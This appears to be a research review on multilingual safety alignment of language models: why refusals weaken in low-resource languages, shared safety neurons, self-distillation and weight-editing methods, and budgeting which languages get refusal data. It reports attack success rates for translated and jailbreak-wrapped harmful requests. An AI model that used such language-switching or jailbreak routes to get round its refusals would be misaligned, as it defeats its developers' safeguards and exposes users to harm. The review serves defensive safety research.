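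The negative values are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. If harmful Amharic requests score lower on average than harmless ones, the AUC should be below 0.5, but they found values far above that in every low-resource language, including Amharic and Swahili. So the two studies conflict in these cases, and the fact that they measure different steps doesn't fully explain why.

The requests are a likely reason, because the harmful and harmless ones that Wang and colleagues translated, and that Aziz and colleagues also used, come from different English datasets. A direction could therefore partly reflect differences in style. When Aziz and colleagues tried their classifiers on two other safety tests, the best one for Gemma still had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless requests) of at least 0.90. The best one for Llama scored only 0.65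 on MultiJail and 0.56 on IndoSafety, where guessing gives 0.50. A single example from the new test raised these scores to 0.77 and 0.71. At least for Llama, recognition seems to depend heavily on the kind of request, which makes the weak LoDNA results easier to believe.

The studies also read the activations at different layers, and the English direction in LoDNA comes from one language instead of ten. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful requests that a model tended not to refuse before computing their directions, which may have made languages with weak refusals look more like English. LoDNA has no comparison with a language such as German, in which Llama refuses reliably, so it is hard to know whether 5% is unusually low or normal for any language other than English.

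*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability*, presented at ICML in 2026, measures how far harmful requests lie from the region that harmless ones occupy. The more this distance falls short of the distance in English, the higher the attack success rate tends to be. This result and Aziz and colleagues' seemingly opposite conclusion could both describe the same shift. As the scores of harmful requests move towards those of harmless ones, the distance shrinks and refusals become less likely, even if the two groups still barely overlap.

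That correlation doesn't show that poor separation causes the failures, since a language with little training text may have both for other reasons. Aziz and colleagues make a good case that models often detect harm in requests they don't refuse, especially Gemma before any adjustment. The case is weaker for Llama.

### Shared neurons and pathways

Other researchers look at individual neurons instead of a direction. *Who Transfers Safety?* ranks the neurons in a model's attention layers by how much its output changes without them. For each language, it lists the top 3% for harmful requests and drops from this list any that are also in the top 3% for harmless ones. The remaining neurons are that language's safety neurons, and those also on the English list are its shared safety neurons. They make up less than 0.3% of the total.

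Languages that share more safety neurons with English had lower attack success rates in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The paper calls this a strong negative correlation but gives no coefficient, and it covers only a few languages.

A related claim, that less safe languages have fewer safety neurons of their own, doesn't fit the paper's other figures. In Llama, 94.8% of the neurons on the English harmless list are also on the English harmful list, compared with 91.0% for Bengali. If the two lists are equally long, as the definition implies, safety neurons make up the remaining 5.2% of the harmful list in English and 9.0% in Bengali. Bengali would then have more safety neurons than English, although its refusals are much weaker. The overlap between the two languages' safety neurons could still be small.

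In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern using a different definition and a different part of the network. High-resource languages shared more safety neurons with one another than low-resource languages shared with any other language. Amplifying the English safety neurons reduced harmful answers in several languages, but the effect varied a lot. Liang and colleagues suggest the effect was weak in languages that rely on other neurons.

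Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, also studied the connections between safety neurons. They looked for pairs in neighbouring layers that tend to be active together on harmful requests, or in which changing one neuron changes the other. They call chains of these pairs safety pathways. Again, models were safer in languages whose pathways overlapped more with those of English.

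All of these correlations have the same weakness. A model that is better at a language will probably process it more like English and also refuse more reliably in it, so overlap may just reflect how good the model is at the language.

### Training that needs less refusal data

If languages share the machinery for refusing, a developer may not need a full set of requests and refusals in each one. One way to exploit this is to train a model to represent the same request alike in every language. Bu, Liu and colleagues do this in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (2026). In its simplest form, an objective of this kind adds a penalty to ordinary English refusal training:

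$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{English refusals}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \big(1 - \cos(h_\ell,\, h_{\text{English}})\big)$$

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of the request in each language, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the representations point in the same direction. The formula illustrates the idea but isn't Bu and colleagues' exact loss. Such training needs translated requests but not translated refusals. According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Bu and colleagues' method still depends heavily on answers in English.

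Self-distillation doesn't need those either. It uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. Suppose the request is in Bengali. The student sees only the Bengali request, while the teacher also gets the English version and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The teacher is therefore more likely to refuse, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's:

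$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\ \big\|\ p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x,\, x_{\text{English}},\, c,\, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The reply *y* has *T* tokens, *c* is the instruction, and *D*_KL measures how far apart the two copies' next-token predictions are. The weight *w_t* is large where the teacher's certainty is high and the student gives the teacher's top token a low probability, so training concentrates on the few words that decide whether a reply is a refusal. If the teacher's certainty is 0.9 and the student gives that token a probability of 10%, the weight before scaling is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81. If the student gives it 95%, the weight is 0.045.

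The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered ten languages. The table shows attack success on MultiJail for the version in which the student writes the replies and the teacher corrects them.

| Test language | In the training data? | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Yes | 13.97% → 2.22% | 22.22% → 3.81% |
| Korean | No | 17.46% → 1.27% | 13.33% → 2.22% |
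| Javanese | No | 39.37% → 5.08% | 19.68% → 16.83% |
| Swahili | No | 69.52% → 4.13% | 94.92% → 67.62% |
| Average of ten | | 21.21% → 2.03% | 21.68% → 10.04% |

Llama improved about as much in the held-out languages as in Bengali. Qwen3 hardly improved in Javanese and still failed in Swahili, but the attack success rates count invalid replies as successful attacks. In the version where the teacher wrote the replies, Qwen3's rate in Swahili was 63.81%, with 57.14% invalid replies and 6.67% unsafe ones. Qwen3 could apparently reason safely about the request in English but not write a usable answer in Swahili.

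This method passes on what the model already does in English, so it won't help a model that is unsafe in English. It also depends on good translations of the requests. Giving the teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English request worked much worse. It left the success rate of attacks on Llama at 11.55% and cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 48.17 to 18.58. With the English request and the instruction, the score was 48.16, though such a test can't rule out over-refusal.

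### Updating only the shared parts

The two neuron studies save less data. Both trained on 802 harmful English requests with refusals and their translations, but they changed under 1% of the model's parameters, only those tied to English safety neurons or pathways. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, training the selected neurons left Llama with an attack success rate of 2.22% on MultiJail, compared with 13.06% after training the same number of random neurons.

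Miao and colleagues also derived a condition for when English data helps another language. Let *g* be the gradient of a language's refusal loss on the shared pathways, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. After a small training step of size η, the loss in the target language changes by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{target}} \approx -\eta\,\big(g_{\text{target}} \cdot g_{\text{English}} + \alpha \lVert g_{\text{target}} \rVert^2\big)$$

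where α is the weight on data in the target language. With English data alone, α is zero, and the loss falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they point in opposite directions, English training makes the target language worse. The second term is never negative, so a language's own data helps even if its gradient has nothing in common with the English one.

Their comparison with English-only training shows both cases.

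| Model and test | Untrained | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | 15.17% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 22.79% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Miao and colleagues list the two untrained rates for Qwen3 the other way round from the table. We assume they swapped them by mistake, because another comparison in their paper has the higher rate on MultiJail (28.11% against 14.42%).

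For Gemma, English data alone gave 73% of the full reduction on AdvBench-x and 84% on MultiJail. For Qwen3, it gave 70% on AdvBench-x and no reduction on MultiJail. The Gemma result casts doubt on the finding in *Who Transfers Safety?* that English-only training made Gemma much less safe, because a similar method with the same number of English examples made it safer. As in the earlier studies, adding translations also added examples.

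Both groups also left one language at a time out of the training data. In Miao and colleagues' test on Gemma, average attack success on MultiJail in the held-out language fell from 10.10% to 3.87% across five languages. The rate fell by 79% in Nepali, compared with 44% in Bengali and 36% in Afrikaans. This doesn't support the paper's suggestion that languages with relatively weak agreement with English on the shared pathways, such as Nepali, may depend more on their own data.

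Liang and colleagues avoid repeated training altogether by calculating a single change to the weights, Δ*W*, for the safety neurons in a layer:

$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \lVert X_{\text{harmful}}\,\Delta W - D \rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert X_{\text{harmless}}\,\Delta W \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \Delta W \rVert^2$$

*X* holds the layer's inputs for harmful and harmless requests, with the harmful ones in the target language. *D* is the gap between the safety neurons' current activity and their activity on the English versions. The first term closes that gap, the second keeps harmless requests unaffected, and the third keeps the change small. The problem has an exact solution, and computing it requires only a few requests and no refusals. Liang and colleagues tested eight languages and report substantially lower attack success in the low-resource ones.

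The developers of these methods ran nearly all the tests themselves, and their measurements don't always agree. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports that Llama 3.1 8B, before any safety training, gave harmful answers to 72.88% of the Bengali requests in AdvBench-x, while Miao and colleagues report 40.12%, although both used GPT-4o as the judge. Miao and colleagues also found that the method from *MPO* (2025) lowered Llama's average rate of harmful answers on MultiJail from 34.92% to 6.22%, but in Neuwinger and colleagues' independent test it slightly raised attack success.

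### Predicting which languages need their own data

A useful prediction would tell a developer how much a language gains from having its own refusal data, beyond what it gets from data in other languages:

$$\text{gain} = a'_{\text{held out}} - a'_{\text{trained}}$$

Here *a′* is the attack success rate after training, either without or with the language. The neuron studies allow a rough estimate for two languages. On MultiJail, *Who Transfers Safety?* gives a gain in Llama of 9.2 points for Bengali (15.23% against 6.03%) and 3.5 for Korean. Miao and colleagues' results for Gemma give 3.2 points for Bengali and 0.3 for Korean. A useful measurement should therefore rank Bengali above Korean in these models.

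The AUC of the harmfulness scores is probably the best candidate, because it needs only labelled requests in the target language. A developer would compute a direction from languages in which the model refuses reliably, use it to score translated requests, and check how well the scores separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A low AUC would suggest that the model doesn't recognise harm in that language and needs more data. An AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way with 32 requests of each kind, and about 0.04 with 200 of each.

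If the AUC is high, the next step is to count the harmful requests that score below the level at which the model usually refuses in English. If many do, a few dozen examples may be enough, as they were for Gemma in Aziz and colleagues' experiment. If most score above that level and the model still doesn't refuse, it may need training to write refusals in that language, or it may not write the language well enough to produce any usable answers. Reading some of its replies to harmless requests would help distinguish these two problems.

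Overlap in safety pathways and agreement between gradients are less practical. Both require refusals in the target language, which the developer hopes to avoid producing, although estimating a gradient might take only a small sample. Overlap is also a weak predictor of whether training will help, since it mostly reflects how well the model already refuses, which an ordinary test of attack success measures more directly. Ranking languages by attack success rate before training would also have put Bengali above Korean, so an internal measurement has to predict better than that to justify the extra work.

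Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these measurements predicts the gain. Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment with Apertus 8B would be a good place to start, because refusals carried over much less well to Zulu and Hausa than to Irish and Welsh, and the refusal rates before training predicted this difference poorly. Researchers could compute the AUC for all 16 held-out languages in the original Apertus model. If it were clearly lower for Zulu and Hausa than for Irish and Welsh, the developer could have known before training that Zulu and Hausa needed their own data.

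## Choosing a set of languages under a fixed budget

Even if a developer knows that Zulu and Hausa need their own refusal data, the money for that data might protect more people if it were spent on Korean or Bengali data, or on defending against new attacks in English.

### Average risk and the weakest language

This is an optimization problem. Let *S* be the set of training languages, *c_ℓ* the cost of adding language *ℓ*, *B* the budget, and *a_ℓ*(*S*) the attack success rate in language *ℓ* after training on *S*. One aim is to make the weighted total as small as possible:

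$$\min_{S}\ \sum_{\ell} w_\ell\, a_\ell(S) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{\ell \in S} c_\ell \le B$$

The first sum covers every language people use with the model, including those outside *S*, so it also counts the protection that training in one language gives to others. The weight *w_ℓ* is language *ℓ*'s share of harmful requests multiplied by the average severity of the harm they could cause.

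The choice of languages can depend on how severe the harmful answers are. RefusEU's test has 100 requests per language in each of 14 categories, so its averages give defamation the same weight as chemical weapons. If a developer thinks one harmful answer about chemical weapons is as bad as 50 defamatory ones, a language in which the model gives three such weapons answers a month matters more than one in which it gives 100 defamatory answers a month.

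The other aim is to protect the weakest language, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language works best:

$$\min_{S}\ \max_{\ell}\ a_\ell(S)$$

Here the maximum should cover only languages in which the model can write a useful answer. Both versions also need a limit on over-refusal.

The two aims can favour different languages. This happens with the 70B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained, if we compare two of their mixtures and assume that 90% of harmful requests are in the six high-resource languages.

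| Training data, 70B model | Average, equal weights | Average, 90% high-resource use | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six high-resource languages | 2.89% | 1.05% | 11.14% (Slovenian) |
| All but English | 2.01% | 1.34% | 8.25% (Polish) |

The six high-resource languages are the better choice when results are weighted by how much each language is used, but the eleven others are better when all languages count equally or when the sets are judged by the weakest language. With weighting by use, the high-resource set is better if its languages account for more than about 80% of harmful requests, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of its traffic to choose between the two sets.

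### A greedy choice

Twelve candidate languages can form 4,095 different training sets, and a hundred can form about 10³⁰, so nobody can try them all. A greedy method starts with the best single language and then keeps adding whichever language lowers the total most for its cost. To do this without training on every set, the developer has to predict how languages combine. The simplest assumption is that each language gets the best protection offered by any chosen one:

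$$\hat a_\ell(S) = \min_{i \in S}\ a_{\ell i}$$

where *a_ℓi* is the attack success rate in language *ℓ* after training on language *i* alone. If the assumption is right and all languages cost the same, the greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the largest possible reduction.

RefusEU's single-language results for the 8B model are enough to choose a set of languages. If all languages have equal weight and cost, English is the best first choice, with an average of 2.52% harmful answers. Adding French lowers the predicted average to 2.01%, mostly because French data works better than English data in French (1.14% against 4.29%) and Slovak (1.87% against 3.63%). Adding Czech improves only the Czech results and lowers the average to 1.96%, or about nine fewer harmful answers in 16,800. Adding German then improves only the German results and lowers the average to 1.92%. Adding any of the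 other eight languages does not lower it further.

The method adds no languages after English if the goal is to improve the weakest language, because no other training language does better on that measure. Latvian is the weakest language after English training, at 6.16%, and training on any other language, including Latvian itself (8.07%), does not lower its figure.

Simpler rules do worse on the same table.

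| Rule for choosing three languages | Choice | Predicted average |
|---|---|---|
| Most native speakers worldwide | English, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.52% |
| Weakest refusals before training | Polish, English, Spanish | 2.52% |
| Most spoken language in each of the three largest branches | English, Spanish, Polish | 2.52% |
| Greedy | English, French, Czech | 1.96% |

By this prediction, Spanish, Portuguese and Polish add nothing to English. The comparison slightly favors the greedy method, which chose its languages using the same numbers that determine its score. The rules could also do better if a language's own data helped more than it did in this experiment. *CREST* states the rule of choosing one or two languages from each cluster. This has the same weakness as choosing by branch, because it ensures variety but doesn't identify which language in each group is good to train on.

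### The prediction fails

The four mixtures that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained make it possible to test the assumption.

| Training data | Predicted, 8B | Actual, 8B | Actual, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2.52% (an input) | 2.52% | 5.12% |
| Six high-resource languages | 1.97% | 3.20% | 2.89% |
| All but English | 2.40% | 2.13% | 2.01% |
| All twelve | 1.92% | 3.52% | 0.47% |

Of the three multilingual mixtures, the one without English worked best for the 8B model and the one with all twelve languages worked worst, the reverse of the predicted order. The largest error is in Slovak, where the predicted rate after training on all twelve languages was 1.87%, the rate after training on French data alone. The actual rate was 9.23%, even though the mixture contained both the French and the Slovak data.

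Part of the error comes from taking the lowest of several noisy numbers. Suppose twelve training languages all truly lead to a rate of 4%, but single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest result would then be about 2.4% on average, and a developer who relied on that number would expect more protection than any of the languages provides.

The assumption also rules out interference between languages and the possibility that a small model gets worse with longer training. The mixtures contained six to twelve times as many examples as the single-language runs, so either could have happened. Even precise single-language results can't reveal these effects, so a pilot has to train on mixtures.

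This needn't take more training runs. Krasnodębska and colleagues used about a dozen to test languages one at a time, and twelve would also be enough to test eleven languages in combination with English. One run would use English alone. Each of the others would add six of the eleven languages, arranged so that every language appears in exactly six runs. Statisticians call this a Plackett–Burman design. If every run uses the same total number of examples, the effect of Czech is

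$$\text{effect of Czech} = \bar a_{\text{six runs with Czech}} - \bar a_{\text{six runs without Czech}}$$

Each language's estimate uses all twelve runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of each estimate is 0.58 points, compared with 1.41 for the difference between two single runs. The design works only if the effects of different languages are roughly additive, so the developer should train again on the most promising set as a check.

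The pilot should also use a model of the intended size. Training the 70B model on all twelve languages made it far safer than training it on English alone, both on average and in its weakest language. This is the best available evidence for covering many languages when training a large model, and a pilot on the 8B model alone would not have shown it.

However, the twelve-language mixture also had more examples, and its attacks were more varied because Krasnodębska and colleagues generated the requests separately in each language. Keeping the total number of examples fixed in the pilot would remove the first difference, and using translations of the same requests in every run would remove the second.

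### Predicting transfer from language features

*Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats a similar choice as a ranking problem. Its program, LangRank, takes a language with little data and ranks other languages by how useful they are likely to be as extra training data. The ranking uses the size of each dataset, the overlap in vocabulary and six measures of distance between languages, including geography, descent and grammar. To learn how to weigh these, LangRank needs the results of an exhaustive search, which covered 2,862 pairs of languages for translation into English.

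Lin and colleagues scored LangRank's top three suggestions for each language. A score of 100 means the suggestions were the best three languages in the right order, and 0 means all three were outside the top ten. Suggesting the second-best language adds about half as much to the score as suggesting the best.

| Task | LangRank | Best single feature | Descent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into English | 51.1 | 29.2 (shared word pieces) | 24.2 |
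| Matching names to a knowledge base | 63.0 | 50.9 (descent) | 50.9 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 28.9 | 15.7 (geography) | 14.8 |
| Analysing sentence structure | 65.0 | 52.3 (shared words) | 32.0 |

Combining features worked much better than any simple rule, but the best single feature changed with the task, so a ranking learned from translation probably wouldn't work for refusals. Building a LangRank for refusals would require a table like RefusEU's for many more languages, since RefusEU covers only 132 pairs from twelve related European languages.

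The distances are also unreliable for the languages for which they are most needed. LangRank takes them from URIEL, a database of language features. *URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31% of the languages for which URIEL gives distances have no data on their structure, and that URIEL fills the gaps with undocumented default values. URIEL gives a grammatical distance of 0.71 between Croatian and Serbian, but only 0.46 between English and French. The paper's own version of the database corrects the first figure to 0, but 87% of its feature values were still missing before Khan and colleagues estimated them.

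Better data might not be enough. *Modality Matching Matters (2025)* argues that both databases use the same kind of geometry for maps, family trees and grammar, even though it suits some of these badly. The missing values also come from an older source, since URIEL relies heavily on the World Atlas of Language Structures, which has over 80% missing data according to *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture (2025)*.

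A more basic objection is that these features are the same for every model. *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer (2025)* points out that even a training language that is perfect in theory is useless if the model can't represent it well. This fits the RefusEU result that English data protected Latvian better than Lithuanian data did. In *DySem (2026)*, which is about judging whether sentences mean the same thing, English was the most useful language in every model tested, and French and Spanish were usually near the top. The order below them varied substantially between models, so a developer shouldn't reuse another model's ranking for the languages in the middle.

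### Measured transfer for truthfulness and pretraining

The closest published method to choosing languages for refusal training is about truthfulness. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, wanted models to answer questions truthfully in nine languages without training on all of them. They measured how far apart each model's representations of the languages were and merged the closest languages into groups. To choose one language from each group, they fine-tuned the model on each candidate *i* separately and measured how much closer this brought all the languages to English:

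$$\text{contribution}(i) = \sum_{\ell} \big[\,d_{\text{before}}(\text{English}, \ell) - d_{\text{after } i}(\text{English}, \ell)\,\big]$$

This step can reveal harm as well as benefit. Training on French brought French closer to English but moved Chinese further away.

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 7B on translations from English into German, Chinese and Arabic, and its average score, which combines truthfulness and informativeness, rose from 22.2 to 31.9. Training on these three languages worked better than training on the whole set, even though the whole set had more data. Gains averaged 15.2 points in the three training languages and 5.9 in the five others apart from English. A small set can therefore give the best average score while most languages gain much less than those in the set.

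It is also unclear whether the method would work for refusals, because a model can represent Zulu and English similarly and still not refuse in Zulu. The result resembles that of RefusEU's 8B model, where English alone did better than all twelve languages together. Both models are small, and the 70B model behaved differently.

Research on pretraining gives a possible reason. The experiments by Longpre and colleagues on 38 languages included training models on different numbers of languages. They describe the resulting prediction error with this formula:

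$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

*K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters in the model, *D* the amount of text per language, and *L*_∞ the error that remains however large the model and dataset are. The positive exponent on *K* means that adding languages leaves less of the model's capacity for each one. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from text in the other languages. To serve four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

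If refusals follow a similar formula, larger models should handle a wide range of languages better. That would be consistent with the difference between the 8B and 70B models, but the formula describes how well a model predicts ordinary text, and nobody has fitted a similar one to refusals.

The same experiments support English and French as training languages. English was among the five most helpful training languages for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest. They also found almost no correlation (−0.11) between how much one language helps another and how much the second helps the first. Refusals can also transfer better in one direction than the other, as they did between English and Latvian in RefusEU.

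### How few examples per language

Instead of choosing, a team could give every language a little data. Miao and colleagues favour including at least some data in each language, because they found that safety learned in high-resource languages doesn't reliably carry over to other languages without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small share of data in the languages they left out might have worked better than none. Neither group tested how little data is enough.

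The successful experiments used hundreds or thousands of examples per language. RefusEU has 2,889 per language. Neuwinger and colleagues trained Apertus 8B on about 4,700 refusals per language and Llama 3.1 8B on about 840, if the refusals were spread evenly across languages. Apertus had more than five times as many refusals but was only slightly safer than Llama in the training languages. The models differ in other ways too, however.

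Around 800 examples per language is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it may be far more than necessary. Aziz and colleagues improved refusals with only 64 examples in a language, but they used the examples to adjust a model's activity while it was answering, not to train it. Nobody seems to have compared training on 100, 300 and 1,000 refusals per language with everything else held fixed. The experiment would be inexpensive, and its result could change how many languages a developer can cover on a fixed budget.

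### What a language costs

Translation is probably the smallest part of the cost. If *n_ℓ* is the number of examples in a language, its cost is

$$c_\ell = F_\ell + n_\ell\,(t_\ell + q_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

where *F_ℓ* is the fixed cost of finding and briefing reviewers, *t_ℓ* the price of translating one example, *h_ℓ* the price of having a person check it, and *q_ℓ* the share of examples checked.

Prices vary a lot between languages and suppliers, so the figures here are only illustrative. Suppose machine translation costs $20 per million characters, so a 1,000-character example costs 2 cents. A reviewer earns $30 an hour and needs two minutes per example, so each review costs $1. Finding and briefing reviewers costs $1,500 per language. The table compares two ways of allocating 12,000 translated examples.

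| Plan | Finding reviewers | Translation | Checking everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples in each of 12 languages | $18,000 | $240 | $12,000 | $30,240 |
| 100 examples in each of 120 languages | $180,000 | $240 | $12,000 | $192,240 |

Both plans have the same number of examples, but spreading them thinly across more languages costs more than six times as much. Halving the number of examples per language would reduce the cost of the wider plan by only about 3%. Fixed costs are also likely to be highest in languages with few qualified reviewers, a difference not included in this calculation.

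Checking a random sample saves more when there are many examples per language. If a reviewer finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen examples, the true error rate is probably below 1%, whether the full set has 1,000 examples or 100,000. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* reports that reviewers checked a random 10% of the translations in XSafety, the ten-language test set, and approved more than 99% of those they checked. More thorough checks are expensive. In *AfriGuard*, native speakers made about 6,000 judgements per language, which would cost $6,000 for each language at the prices above.

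Without human checks, both plans would cost $240, and the budget would hardly limit the number of languages. Neuwinger and colleagues relied mostly on models to translate and judge the more than one million training prompts they produced, and collected just 600 human judgements in 11 languages. Those judgements would cost about $600 at the same prices, plus the cost of finding reviewers, but this approach leaves most of the languages unchecked by anyone who speaks them.

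A developer can also save by translating only the requests and leaving the refusals in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the request, and that attacks on it succeeded at most 2% of the time in their test. The drawback is that users who write in other languages get refusals in English.

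A long list of supported languages is weak evidence that a developer obtained safety data in each of them. For example, the Qwen Team's classifiers are listed as supporting 119 languages but were trained on safety data in far fewer.

### More attacks or more languages

Translating an attack into another language also uses budget that could go to a new attack. With a budget of 12,000 translated examples across 12 languages, a developer could translate the same 1,000 English attacks into every language, or collect 12,000 different attacks and translate each into only one. Translation costs the same either way, but the second plan shows the model twelve times as many attacks.

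Tests of existing models can show which is more urgent. Neuwinger and colleagues compared ordinary harmful requests, both in English and in translation, with requests that name local groups or events. They also put the local requests inside jailbreak prompts, which are meant to get around a model's refusals.

| Model | English | Translated | Local | Local, in a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
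| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 10.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 24.6% |

Olmo's main weakness is handling requests in other languages, so translated refusals are a good use of its budget. Llama does worse on plain English requests than on translated ones, so its developer should start with more varied English data. Apertus v1.5 looks safe on ordinary requests in any language, but jailbreak prompts succeed about a quarter of the time, and translating more plain requests would do little to lower that rate.

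After Apertus v1.5 was trained on data that included jailbreak prompts, the rate fell from 24.6% to 0.3%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style rose slightly, from 8.7% to 11.6%.

Each English request in this training data produced about 100 refusal examples across the 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues stopped at three phrasings of each request and five sets of fillings per language because adding more brought diminishing gains in diversity and quality. If refusals carry over between languages as well as their results suggest, repeating every request in every language is probably wasteful. A developer could translate each request into three or four languages and use different languages for the next request, so that every language still gets a wide range of attacks. No published experiment seems to have compared this approach with translating every request into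 every language.

### A procedure

For a developer whose model already refuses most harmful requests in English, the evidence supports roughly the following steps.

1. **Measure.** Test the current model on at least 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in every language for which usable translations exist, and count unusable replies separately. At an attack success rate of 5%, 200 requests give a margin of error of about 3 points either way. That is enough to find a language at 30%, but not to tell 2% from 3%. Combine the rates with use and severity to get a first ranking, and keep a separate list of the weakest languages in which the model writes well.

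2. **Set languages aside.** Before any training, choose two groups of languages that will get no refusal data. Use one to compare training sets and keep the other for a single test at the end. Both should include languages with no close relative in the training data and some with very little text, since an average over languages like Bosnian and Galician says little about Zulu.

3. **Pilot.** Train copies of the actual model on English alone, English and three or four varied languages, and English and a dozen or more. Give each copy the same total number of examples, the same attacks and the same proportion of harmless requests. Repeat each run at least three times, because the odd results in RefusEU suggest that single runs can mislead. Machine translation with automatic checks is good enough at this stage for languages that translation systems handle well.

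4. **Add languages.** If the wider mixtures do better, add languages in order of weighted improvement per dollar, several at a time. Start with those that stayed weak in the pilot, and pay for human checking there first. If more English data does just as well, spend the money on new attacks.

5. **Test on the held-out languages.** Use the group that played no part in the choice, with new requests, some of them written by native speakers instead of translated. If a language is much weaker than the rest, give it its own data and replace it in the held-out group, since it can no longer show how far refusals carry over.

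6. **Stop.** Stop when the next group of languages brings less than the margin of error, or when over-refusal reaches the limit. With 16,800 test requests and rates around 2%, chance in the requests alone can produce a difference of about 0.3 points between two models. French, with a predicted gain of 0.5 points in the greedy example, would have been worth testing, but Czech, at 0.05, would not.

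Some languages will remain weak after this, and more refusal data may not be the best way to help them. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that, for small models, translating a harmless request into English and the answer back gave more fluent and correct text in low-resource languages than letting the model answer directly. They didn't test whether translation also made harmful answers less likely. It could easily do so for a model that refuses well in English, provided the translated request keeps its harmful meaning.
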